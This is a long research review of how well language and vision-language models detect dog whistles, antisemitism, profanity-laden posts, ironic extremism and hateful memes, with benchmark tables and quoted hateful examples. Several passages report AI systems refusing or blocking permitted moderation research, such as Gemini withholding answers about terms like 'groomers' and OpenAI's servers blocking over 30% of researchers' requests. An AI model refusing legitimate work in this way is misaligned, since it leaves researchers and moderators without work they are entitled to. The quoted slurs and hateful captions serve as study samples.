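| Share of answers with the coded meaning | No hint of secrecy | Prompt says the term "secretly" means something |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
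| Definition included | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the coded meaning of 80% of the dog whistles at least once. The model therefore often contained the relevant information but used it only when the prompt gave a suitable hint. This is a problem for moderation, where nobody tells the model which word may be coded.

GPT-3 also did better on terms from speeches and mainstream politics (56% of answers) than on internet slang (29%). Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose dog whistles. This could explain the gap, since journalists probably write more about politicians' dog whistles than about those of small online groups. If so, the model would be weakest on the dog whistles that moderators are least likely to know.

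The researchers also tested Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of text. They filled the gaps in 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary names for groups, slurs or dog whistles. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles as the least toxic. It also scored sentences with slurs lower than those with ordinary names such as "Jewish", perhaps because it didn't recognise some of the slurs as words for groups of people.

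Kruk and colleagues moved from isolated terms to whole sentences. They gave four models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Of the other 50, half used a dog-whistle word innocently and half contained no such word. The models had to say whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. The researchers also recruited 62 crowd workers, who had an easier job, because they could choose the terms and definitions from a list. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini below come from prompts that included a few worked examples:

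| | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle present? (accuracy) | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| Which words? (F1) | 34% | 68% | 76% |
| What do they mean? (F1) | 30% | 62% | 74% |

Both models easily beat the crowd workers, which supports Meta's view that a model can recognise codes that an ordinary reviewer would miss. But experts might have done much better than the crowd. The models sometimes detected that a sentence contained a dog whistle but then picked out another provocative phrase instead, much as GPT-4 did with "Kyle".

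A second experiment required less knowledge from the models, because the prompt gave the dog whistle, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing it. The model had to pick out the sentences that used the coded meaning. The researchers repeated each question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. With this filter, GPT-4 reached a precision of 96% but missed more coded uses.

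The researchers then used this method, with three repetitions, on more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained words from the glossary. GPT-4 identified 16,550 coded uses. When the researchers checked 400 of them by hand, 85% had the coded meaning in the glossary. About 4% more had a different coded meaning. For example, one Reddit comment used "terrorists" to mean liberals instead of Muslims.

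Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to a code without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney spoke of a "terrorist campaign" while warning that Muslims feared a war against Islam. GPT-4 treated her speech like one that used the term to cast suspicion on Muslims. The prompt had supplied the coded meaning, but the model still misjudged how she was using the term. A platform can supply meanings only for codes it already knows about, so this method helps little with new ones.

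### Putting the policy in the prompt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested models in a way closer to how a platform would use them. They gave eight open models the IHRA definition of antisemitism, with its list of examples, as the policy to apply. The models then judged 11,315 tweets from the collection that Jikeli and colleagues had labelled under the same definition. About 17% of the tweets were antisemitic.

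The most successful prompt instructed the models to look for sarcasm, coded language, quotation and news reporting, decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compare the tweet with the definition, and consider the author's attitude to Jews. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered this prompt 30 times for each tweet, and the researchers took the majority answer. Its F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for simpler prompts. A system that caught two-thirds of the antisemitic tweets, and was right about two-thirds of those it flagged, would score about the same.

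That is far from good enough to remove posts without review. But on an earlier, smaller version of the collection, the same model scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that other researchers reported for a version of GPT-3.5 trained specifically to detect antisemitism. So a good prompt can apparently replace a large set of training examples, as OpenAI and Meta hope.

Patel and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time. Most models did worse without either the instruction to look for sarcasm and criticism or the question about promotion or awareness. But removing the step that compared the tweet with the definition seemed to help most of them. Adding the definition's examples to a simple prompt made two models worse. In this test, the models gained more from advice on how to read a tweet than from a longer statement of the rule.

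The researchers then examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged. The largest group, 28%, contained offensive language or stereotypes, which the models tended to flag even when the tweet wasn't antisemitic. Another 25% quoted somebody or reported news, and in these the models more often missed antisemitism. Sarcasm accounted for only 6%, but calculating how often the models misjudged sarcasm would also require the number of sarcastic tweets they got right. The 6% is probably also too low. One tweet mocked the conspiracy theory that George Soros controls all Jews by feigning shock that he doesn't. All eight models called it antisemitic, and the researchers counted it as an error about opinion rather than sarcasm.

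The models also made mistakes on posts that weren't subtle. They flagged one by a baseball fan who was sorry to have missed a giveaway of Kiké Hernández figurines, because the player's first name resembles a slur, and another in which someone had mistyped "likes".

Some of the missed tweets were probably impossible to judge from the text alone. Jikeli's annotators could open images, links and replies, while the models received only the text. In several cases a model's explanation included a request for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that it was needed. Those errors fit the argument of EFF and the Oversight Board better than the idea that models can't read coded or ironic text.

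Some models also failed to give a usable answer, including Gemma 3 12B, which failed on 15% of the tweets across all the prompts. Kruk and colleagues had similar trouble with Gemini, because Google's software blocked some answers about words such as "groomers" even after the researchers turned down the adjustable safety filters. A moderation system can't skip offensive posts, since it exists to judge them. Answering "ambiguous" is different from giving no usable answer, because it may be correct.

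### Swear words and differences between systems

The baseball error suggests that models sometimes react to a word and not to what the sentence says. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested this by separating hatefulness from profanity. Their material included polite hatred, such as "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia", and harmless swearing, such as a complaint about a late train. They tested Perspective API and several small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on sentences about five groups, in several languages, with no examples in the prompt:

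| | Perspective API | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, no profanity | 13% | 74% | 77% | 92% |
| Hateful, with profanity | 60% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Harmless, no profanity | 100% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Harmless, with profanity | 95% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Perspective missed nearly all of the polite hatred. The two language models did much better, but still missed about a quarter of it and wrongly flagged a similar share of the harmless swearing. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues added a swear word to the end of harmless English sentences. All the models became less accurate, and the larger ones generally lost more accuracy.

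Adding examples to the prompt reduced one kind of error but sometimes increased the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on polite hatred rose from 57% to 84%, but accuracy on harmless profanity fell from 92% to 82%. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to call any post hateful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already reported that GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral were too sensitive when judging implicit hate, so a higher score on hateful posts may be partly due to a model flagging more posts of every kind.

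These sentences are easier to read than dog whistles, because the one about Namibia means what it appears to mean. The models Ye and colleagues tested are also far smaller than the best ones. But a platform that used such a small model to screen posts for a larger one could let through politely written extremist posts.

The choice of model also affects what gets removed. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on about 1.3 million sentences generated by combining 125 groups with a fixed set of phrases. Most sentences attacked a group, and many also called for action against it. Each system scored each sentence's hatefulness from 0 to 1. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for a moderation tool from Mistral.

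The systems' scores differed more for some groups than for others. Attacks on "woke people" scored 0.94 with Mistral's tool but 0.42 with OpenAI's. Scores for attacks on Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation, which most platforms' rules protect, than about education, class or people's interests.

Part of this disagreement may come from the study's design, because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see how each model already understood it. A platform that supplied its own policy might get more similar answers. The scores also overstate the difference in decisions, since a company can set a higher threshold for a system that gives higher scores. Still, the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the best of 2024, and they disagreed even about blunt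 sentences without irony.

The researchers also put slurs into friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". The Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Either approach could be reasonable for a platform, although ignoring the sentiment flags people who use a slur affectionately for their own group. Two platforms with identical written rules could treat the same half-joking post differently if they bought different models.

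### Adding background and conversation

If models fail because posts leave things out, supplying the missing information should help. Brook and Markov had Gemini write a short note on the likely background of each *Latent Hatred* tweet, then gave both to their classifier. Its macro F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for deciding whether a tweet was hateful, and from 0.51 to 0.53 for identifying the type of hate.

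The notes also caused new mistakes. With them, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets, nearly 4% of the test set, that it had caught without them. One of these called for killing all Christians, and Gemini's note discussed the long history of Christianity, which apparently made the input look more like an encyclopedia entry than a threat. The classifier also wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had passed without the notes. In one, the author warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American white nationalist movement, would ruin people's lives. The note correctly described groypers as racists and antisemites, but the classifier didn't detect that the author opposed the movement and flagged the tweet.

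The surrounding conversation made even less difference in a more recent test. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, collected 7,388 replies in English and Danish from Twitter, Reddit and the far-right network Gab. They trained four small classifiers to judge whether a reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the comment above it. Each classifier was trained once on the reply alone and once on the reply together with that comment. Adding the comment raised the best average F1 only from 81.6% to 82.0%, and it lowered one classifier's score by two points.

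The classifiers probably made little use of the extra text, so this result may not count against the view of EFF and the Oversight Board that missing context is a large part of the problem. Readers often can't tell whether someone agrees with a comment without reading the comment, yet the best classifier's F1 on that question rose only from 0.71 to 0.72 with the extra text. Modern language models are much better at relating one passage to another, so the same test could turn out differently for them.

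People change their judgements of posts when they see the surrounding conversation. Brook and Markov describe an earlier study by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labelled 18% of posts as abusive without the context and 10% with it. If that is typical, a system that sees only the post will wrongly flag many that look harmless in context. But when Menini's team added the context to a classifier's input, its performance fell. Other studies that Brook and Markov review found gains of two to six points from adding earlier comments or article titles. None of these experiments included the author's posting history, which may matter more than the preceding comment when a post is ironic.

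### Extremist writing in training data

Nearly all of these tests concern hate speech in general, and none measured how a leading 2026 model handles ironic extremist posts. Scores from GPT-3 or GPT-4 can't show this, because the newer models are far more capable and may fail on different posts. The most direct evidence on extremist text comes from *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), a study of how much extremist writing is in language models' training data.

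Four open models judged a random sample of 200,000 texts from Dolma, a public collection of English text for training models. They judged every text against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from the researchers J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. The models also received a combined prompt asking whether a text met any of the three definitions. This tested their consistency, because a text that meets one definition must also meet the combined one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then reviewed every text the models had flagged.

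| Combined definition | Texts flagged | Upheld by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 (22%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 (28%) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 (46%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 (56%) |

Llama failed the consistency check. It flagged more texts under Berger's definition alone (1,356) than under the combined prompt, which shouldn't happen if it was applying the definitions as written. The two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, flagged far fewer texts. GPT-4o mini agreed with them more often than with the older models, even though the newer models are less than half the size of the older ones. That fits Meta's claim that newer models do better, but agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right.

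Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, therefore closely read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had upheld, ten for each definition. She counted a text as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories. Only ten of the 30 did, five under the British definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's.

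Most of the others fell into four groups. Six were hateful but contained no extremist narrative, four were highly partisan or violent, and four were news articles about extremists or terrorism. Another four concerned politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis couldn't classify them without knowing more about the local situation. A platform that also bans hate speech would have been right to remove the six hateful texts, bringing the total to 16 of 30. The news articles are a more worrying error, similar to the models' confusion over quotations in Patel's study.

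The sample is very small. Five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so the ranking of the definitions could easily change with more texts. Only one expert read the texts, and specialists often disagree about difficult material. The texts were also unlike most platform posts, with some running to four pages, and the models were instructed in the prompt to ignore who had written them.

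The precision is low partly because extremist texts are so rare. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 texts contain extremist narratives or hate speech. If a model found all 100 and wrongly flagged another 100, half of its flags would be wrong, even though it had misjudged only one in 2,000 of the other texts. On a platform where such posts are equally rare, a system that almost never misreads an ordinary post could still be wrong about half of the posts it removes.

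The study can't measure how many extremist texts the models missed. The researchers would have had to reread almost 200,000 rejected texts, and a smaller sample would have told them little. Suppose Gemma 4 had missed another 100. Someone who read 1,000 of the rejected texts would have about a 61% chance of finding none of them:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.61$$

Nikolaev and Mattheis accept this and treat their estimate as a minimum. Without the number of missed texts, nobody can calculate recall or F1 for these models. The second check may have added to the misses. GPT-4o mini rejected 173 of the 390 texts that Gemma 4 had flagged under the combined definition, and Mattheis read none of those 173.

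A person read a text only if two models had flagged it as extremist, so the missed texts probably include more coded and ironic writing than the flagged ones. Mattheis classified one of the 30 texts as an attempt to make extreme beliefs seem normal, and she and Nikolaev note that people often write such texts so that they don't break any rules.

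## How well vision-language models read memes and use context

A caption and a picture can each be harmless and still make a hateful meme together. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meme that puts monkeys beside children with the caption "spot the difference". The caption comes from puzzle books, and neither kind of picture is offensive alone, but together they compare the children to animals. A system that reads only the text cannot tell that this meme is hateful. Listing what is in the picture helps little, because the system still has to work out why somebody put these things together.

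### What a picture adds

*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) divides what readers take from a meme into ten parts. The simplest are the visible words and objects. The harder ones include the background knowledge a reader needs, the analogy between words and picture, and the author's intention.

One meme tested in *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires most of these. It shows a wheelchair with the caption "the hardest part to eat", and the joke depends on "vegetable", an insulting word for a severely disabled person. A model can read the caption and recognise the wheelchair but still miss the insult if it doesn't connect them through the slang. One model judged the meme harmless, explaining that a wheelchair is "a tool for mobility, not a derogatory symbol".

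Many memes also reuse a template, a familiar picture or layout to which people add new captions. Regular readers know what kind of joke to expect from a template, so they notice when someone uses it for something nastier. A model that doesn't know the template may mistake its standard wording for the message. Background knowledge also varies between countries, which is one reason the annotators in the study by Bui and colleagues labelled the same memes differently.

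Irony is a further problem because vision-language models tend to describe an image's literal content. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday". People understand at once that the poster is complaining about work, but the models often describe the dog and repeat the caption. A model that treats an ironic extremist meme this way will report a smiling cartoon character and a friendly sentence.

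De Giorgis and colleagues tested eight open models on 609 multiple-choice questions about 307 memes. Models trained to follow instructions and to reason did much better than the others, but questions about what the meme's author meant remained difficult. Another vision-language model wrote the questions and answers for 1,000 memes, and the researchers kept only the 307 for which human judges accepted both the toxicity question and its answer. This probably removed many memes that the question-writing model had misunderstood, so the test may be too easy.

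### The Hateful Memes Challenge

The best-known test of whether models can combine words and pictures is the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 competition with 10,000 memes from Facebook. To stop models from succeeding with only the caption or only the picture, its designers included "benign confounders", harmless memes that look hateful if you ignore one or the other.

One hateful meme in the collection has the caption "family trip in Mexico" under a picture of border guards with a distressed migrant family. A confounder could keep the caption and show a family on a beach. Another could keep the picture and replace the caption with a neutral description of the scene. In both cases the model has to detect that the combination has changed.

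Suppose a test has 100 hateful memes, each paired with a harmless meme that has the same caption. A model that reads only captions must give both memes in a pair the same answer, so it gets one of them right and scores 50%. The real collection is less strict, because it also contains ordinary harmless memes and memes whose words or picture are hateful on their own.

Scores have risen considerably since then, although researchers use different measures and versions of the test. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on 2,000 of the memes, PromptHarm, a method from 2022, classified about 64% correctly, while GPT-4o classified about 77% correctly with no special training. In 2025, Mei and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 81.1% for their own system, ExPO-HM, and presented it as the best result so far. The small vision-language model they started from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 59.8% when they simply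 asked it for an answer.

Even a model with a perfect score might misread memes that people actually post. The organisers made the memes for the competition, so the collection doesn't capture how users change a template or how a code spreads through a community. Each meme also has only one label and comes without an account history or replies.

Models also seem to learn patterns specific to the collection of memes they were trained on. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained four classifiers on PrideMM, a collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, and tested them on the Hateful Memes Challenge. The classifiers judged only 55% to 61% of the memes correctly. The best one had scored 77% on PrideMM, so its accuracy fell 16 percentage points, even though the task was still to decide whether a meme was hateful.

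### Three ways to make models look further

Mei and colleagues trained a model much as companies train human moderators, who get a manual listing the groups the rules protect and defining what counts as an attack. The model first learned from a policy manual that covered the groups memes target and detailed categories such as dehumanising or mocking people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the first half of this stage, it answered only questions about the manual's categories and target groups, and after that it also had to judge whether a meme was hateful.

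The model had to write an explanation before each decision, which in earlier attempts had often made the decisions worse. With standard reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% when it explained first, compared with 75.0% for a version trained to answer directly. Mei and colleagues think the explanations often named the wrong target or kind of attack, and that rewarding a correct yes or no taught the model too little about why that answer was correct.

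They therefore added a reward based on how certain the model was after writing its explanation. If it then gives a probability $p$ that the meme is hateful, its uncertainty is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 when the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$) and about 0.08 when it is 99% sure. The model earns a bonus for being certain and right, and also for being uncertain when it is wrong, but loses points for being certain and wrong. These are the F1 scores on the Hateful Memes Challenge as the researchers added each step:

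| Training | Is it hateful? | What kind of attack? | Which group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| With the policy manual | 75.8% | 70.8% | 70.2% |
| With detailed questions first | 78.4% | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| With the reward for certainty | 81.1% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The biggest gains are in naming the attack and the target, which moderators need to know to apply a rule. The gain on the basic question is smaller than it looks, because an earlier system that answered directly and looked up similar memes had already reached 80.2%. The bonus for certainty relies on each meme having one right label, so when readers disagree about a meme, this training still pushes the model towards whichever answer the annotators recorded.

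Wang and colleagues changed the prompt that accompanied each meme, but not the model itself. They first had GPT-4o explain how a model might misjudge each meme in a labelled library. For a hateful meme, the explanation might be that neutral words can make a dehumanising picture seem harmless. For a harmless one, it might be that a sensitive topic can make a friendly joke look like an attack. When a new meme arrives, the system finds the two most relevant memes in the library and adds their explanations to the prompt.

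The system looks for memes that work the same way, even if they look different. It compares their general theme, the people shown, the technique, and how the author used that technique. Two memes that both relied on the "vegetable" insult had a similarity of 0.55 when the system compared only their words and pictures, and 0.95 when it also compared how the jokes worked.

The researchers tested this on 6,626 memes from five collections, each with its own question, such as whether a meme was hateful or sarcastic. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.6% overall, and from 68.9% to 82.5% on sarcasm. But on hateful memes, the accuracy of one version of the open model InternVL fell from 74.2% to 72.8%.

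Much of the improvement may come from giving the model any warnings at all, rather than from finding the right ones. For another InternVL model, the average F1 score was 59.4% without the method and 70.9% with it. When the researchers drew the candidate memes at random, the score was still 66.9%, which preserves almost two-thirds of the gain. Perhaps it helps just to remind a model that memes can be ironic and that sensitive words can be innocent. Similarly, Patel and colleagues' models judged tweets about Jews better when prompted to look for sarcasm and quotation.

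Zhao and colleagues addressed the cartoon-dog problem by training a model to describe a meme literally, then infer why someone combined those words with that picture, and finally state the author's intention. During training, they penalized the model if its final statement was too similar to its literal description. This and related changes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 68.7% to 78.1% on abusive memes and from 74.8% to 83.7% on sarcastic posts.

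Zhao and colleagues also found that when the penalty for literal readings is too strong, the model finds hidden meanings in posts that have none. A platform using such a model would remove sincere posts misclassified as ironic.

### Allusive memes that still fail

According to Mei and colleagues, the memes that ExPO-HM still misjudged mostly need either several steps of reasoning or knowledge that isn't in the meme. The researchers give three examples, all labelled hateful, that both ExPO-HM and the standard version judged harmless.

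In one meme, the caption "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" presents the person pictured as extremely unintelligent. The model took it as harmless wordplay and missed the stereotype about people with intellectual disabilities. Another meme says that, about 17 and a half years earlier, the United States let in 19 people who should have been kept out. This refers to the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and the researchers read it as an attack on immigrants. In the third, someone calls for a garbage collector to deal with "so much trash", and the model missed that "trash" meant the people in the picture.

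Not all three are clearly failures of understanding. In its explanation of the second meme, the standard version recognised the reference to a tragic event but treated the caption as an argument about immigration. Many people would call the caption a hateful generalisation about immigrants, while others would call it a crude argument for stricter border checks. A platform would have to decide how its rule treats such arguments before it could call either answer wrong, so this case looks more like the disputes among annotators than a failure to recognise a code. The garbage meme is a clearer error because the model had the picture and didn't use it.

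In Wang and colleagues' main example of a failure, the system classified a meme satirising Donald Trump as benign, although annotators had labelled it offensive. The system had retrieved a warning that satire can hide offensive content, but it gave more weight to the target being a public figure. This is a mistake by the dataset's standards, but the system might well have been right under a policy like Meta's, which leaves room for satire and protects groups of people more than politicians.

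Mei and colleagues suggest looking up relevant history and stereotypes for the model, which could help it interpret the reference to the hijackers. This would help less with the Trump meme, where the model apparently interpreted the joke correctly but its judgement of whether the joke was acceptable differed from the annotators'. Wang and colleagues attribute that failure to the subjective boundary between satire and offence.

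### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An accuracy score also counts lucky guesses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, half of them hateful, and read the reasons the models gave. GPT-4o mini did best, catching 57% of the hateful memes after seeing three examples, while Qwen2-7B caught about a third. All four models are small or have since been replaced by better ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

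One meme in the collection used the template "white people: is this X?" with the caption "is this a shooting range" to joke about shooting Black children. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled it hateful, but on the grounds that the template insulted white people, and it ignored the caption. LLaVA correctly judged a misogynistic meme, but its explanation quoted a phrase about "the most dangerous people on the planet" that wasn't in the meme.

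Errors like these matter even when the verdict is right. A model that flags a meme because of its template will probably also flag harmless jokes that use the same template, and might allow the shooting-range joke in a different one. A user who appeals would also receive an explanation unrelated to the rule they broke.

Chowdhury and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their examples show only that it can. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, because the researchers prompted the models to give the classification first and the justification afterwards. GPT-4o mini might have based its classification on the shooting range and then given a poor explanation.

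A model that explains a meme before judging it can still misread the joke, even when it reaches the right verdict. ExPO-HM correctly judged a meme that showed dogs with the caption "a group of men", but part of its explanation was that using a dog to represent men is prejudice against animals. Human judges found that its decisions always followed logically from its explanations, but they rated the explanations' helpfulness at only 2.2 out of 4 on average, up from 1.6 for the standard version.

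The models in Chowdhury and colleagues' study often made less subtle errors. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Qwen and Claude missed the cruelty of the "family trip in Mexico" meme. Qwen correctly described the border guards and the migrants but found nothing offensive in the combination. None of the four models understood a joke about a child with cancer.

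LLaVA also reversed its classification of a Holocaust joke illustrated with a photograph of Nazi soldiers. With no examples in the prompt, it recognised the soldiers and classified the meme as hateful. After three unrelated examples, it described them as people "possibly from a past era" and classified the meme as harmless. Examples of a platform's decisions can therefore make a model less accurate if they don't resemble the post it has to judge, at least with a model this weak.

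### Small changes and newer models

A single word or object can determine what a meme means. In September 2026, Sharma and Patil published MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes, each paired with the smallest change that should reverse its label. One meme congratulates the reader on having "completed Netflix". Replacing "Netflix" with "Jews" would turn a joke about watching too much television into one about genocide. Another shows children holding video game controllers above the words "shoot them". If they held real guns instead, a remark about a game would become a call for violence. A third shows Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* calling a toilet roll "my precious", which would become praise for Nazism if he were holding a swastika.

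These are the kinds of edits that extremists and satirists make to each other's memes. The decisive detail was in the text in 76% of the memes, in the picture in 19%, and in both in 5%. This suggests that a new caption alone can turn many extremist memes into satire, or the reverse. The pictures still matter, though, because a decisive word may need the picture to make sense.

Sharma and Patil also built a classifier, MemePIVOT, that matches words with small areas of the picture and combines these matches with information about the meme as a whole. It can leave words and areas unmatched to keep irrelevant details from affecting the result. Its accuracy in detecting hateful memes in the new collection was 71.4%, compared with 71.1% for an older method and 55% for labelling every meme hateful. The gain was larger for sarcasm, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.2%.

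The idea behind the collection is better than the test so far, because the researchers described the changes in words but scored the classifiers only on the original memes. The results therefore can't show whether a classifier would change its answer if "Jews" replaced "Netflix". GPT-5.5 wrote the labels and the proposed changes, three other models checked them, and people then removed memes that seemed ambiguous or unreliable. This filtering keeps the data clean, but it discards the memes that matter most for strategic ambiguity.

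The same researchers tested four large models from 2026 on 354 memes from HarMeme, a collection about COVID-19. They compared them with MemePIVOT, which had trained on other memes from the collection:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | 88.0% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.52 |

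Sharma and Patil conclude that specialised classifiers still beat the best general models and cost far less to run. That is true for this collection, but the comparison put the general models at a disadvantage. They received a one-sentence definition of "harmful" that covered anything with "the potential to cause harm", and they could answer only 0 or 1. MemePIVOT had learned from thousands of examples what the annotators meant by the word. The earlier results on new collections suggest that this knowledge may not help much elsewhere.

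The AUROC figures exaggerate the gap further. AUROC measures how well a system ranks memes. MemePIVOT could give every meme a different score, but a model that answers only 0 or 1 gives many memes the same score. Its AUROC is then the average of the share of harmful memes it flags and the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

Other recent models did better when Zhao and colleagues asked them whether memes were abusive. Gemini 3 Flash was right 81.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.3% and GPT-5.4-mini 74.6%. These models are cheaper than the ones Sharma and Patil tested, so the difference probably comes mostly from the memes and the instructions. The prompt for this task told models to describe the meme first and then look for dog whistles, stereotypes and implicit attacks.

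Gemini 3 Flash also recognised sarcasm in 86.9% of cases, but it did less well, at 71.3%, when judging whether a comment fitted the feeling the poster really meant to express. Its descriptions of posters' intentions in its own words were harder to score, because an accurate paraphrase can share few words with the reference answer. They had an average overlap of 44.9% with the reference answers on ROUGE-L, a measure that compares the order of words, but this doesn't mean that the model misunderstood more than half of the posts.

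OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests. Some of the errors may already be gone, though a platform would have to check that on its own material. The companies' safety filters sometimes prevent researchers from running such checks. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison after the company's servers blocked more than 30% of their requests.

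The bigger limitation for judging extremist irony is that none of these collections focuses on what extremist movements post. Some define "harmful" so broadly that a picture of a cigarette counts because it might encourage smoking. Wang and colleagues came closer to current politics with 500 memes about subjects such as gun control and foreign policy, posted on X between April and July 2025. Their method raised an InternVL model's accuracy on these memes from 67.0% to 72.6%, compared with the 60% it would have scored by calling every meme harmless. But they counted a meme as harmful if it ridiculed a person or organisation or might cause anyone emotional discomfort, a definition that would cover most political cartoons.

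A more useful test could start with a collection like Schmid and colleagues' set of far-right Telegram memes. Researchers would need to add parodies of those memes, news articles that reproduce them, and ordinary jokes that use the same templates. Otherwise, a model could score well by labeling every meme with a far-right symbol as extremist.

### Taking the author into account

Most of these tests give the model a meme but no information about who posted it. The best evidence on how models use that information comes from Davidson's *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Davidson gave models a hate speech policy and showed them simulated social media posts that varied in the slurs they contained, the user's demographics and other features. He then compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854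 people.

This kind of study is called a conjoint experiment. The researcher builds each post from several features and varies them independently, so that posts with a certain feature are otherwise similar on average to posts without it. The effect of a feature, such as the author belonging to the group that a slur targets, is then the difference in how often people or models flag the post:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{feature present}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{feature absent}).$$

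Suppose people flag a slur 70% of the time when an outsider uses it and 40% when the author belongs to the group it targets. Membership lowers the rate by 30 percentage points. A model that flags 80% and 50% of the same posts is stricter than people but adjusts for membership by the same amount. A model that flags 55% in both cases matches people's overall average but doesn't adjust for membership at all.

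Davidson found that larger, more advanced models took context into account and that their judgements were closely aligned with people's. This is good evidence that AI systems can do more than react to forbidden words. It also supports defenders of the models, who reply to EFF and the Oversight Board that a platform can supply the missing context and the model will use it.

The models, especially the smaller ones, still had biases related to demographics and particular words. Whether considering an author's identity is a use of context or a bias can depend on the policy. A model has to consider who the author is if the rules allow people to reclaim a slur for their own group, but treating authors differently because of their race is discrimination if the rules ban the slur for everyone. Davidson could increase the models' sensitivity to context by changing the prompt but couldn't eliminate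 it, so a platform that wants to treat every author alike can't rely on a prompt to do so.

The comparison with people can also hide a bias. If participants were more lenient towards some groups for no good reason, a model that copied them would look well aligned.

Some of the models in Davidson's study responded especially strongly to visual signs of identity. Kamruzzaman (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, studied how models rate politeness and offensiveness, and found less racial and gender bias when a picture rather than text conveyed the person's identity, though some bias remained. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks differed and only some of Davidson's models reacted strongly to pictures. A profile photo and a written biography may therefore affect a decision differently even if they give the same information. Models also resemble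 people in that they do more reasoning about the posts that people take longer to judge, as Davidson (2025) reports in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*.

None of this tests whether a model can detect when someone is lying about what they mean. Davidson chose the features of the simulated posts, so no author had a purpose to hide. The features were also true by design, so neither the models nor the participants had reason to doubt a profile indicating that the user belonged to a certain group.

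Extremists can fake the profile information that a model uses as context. Someone who wants to use a slur could pick a photo that makes them look like a member of the group it targets, and someone who posts Nazi jokes could write "satire account" in their biography. A model that is good at using context might accept these false signals because it relies on the same signals to treat real satirists fairly. A model that ignores context would avoid this mistake but would misjudge many honest users.

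To measure this, researchers would need posts by people whose aims are known from other sources, such as leaked chats or long fieldwork like N'Guessan's. They could then show a model only what the public saw and check how often it wrongly classified a post as just a joke.

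## Whether detection keeps up when coded language changes

If a platform learns that "rocket scientists" can mean migrants and starts removing German memes that use the phrase that way, the people posting them could switch to another compliment within days. The platform would then have to find the new phrase, while its system might keep flagging people who write about actual rocket scientists.
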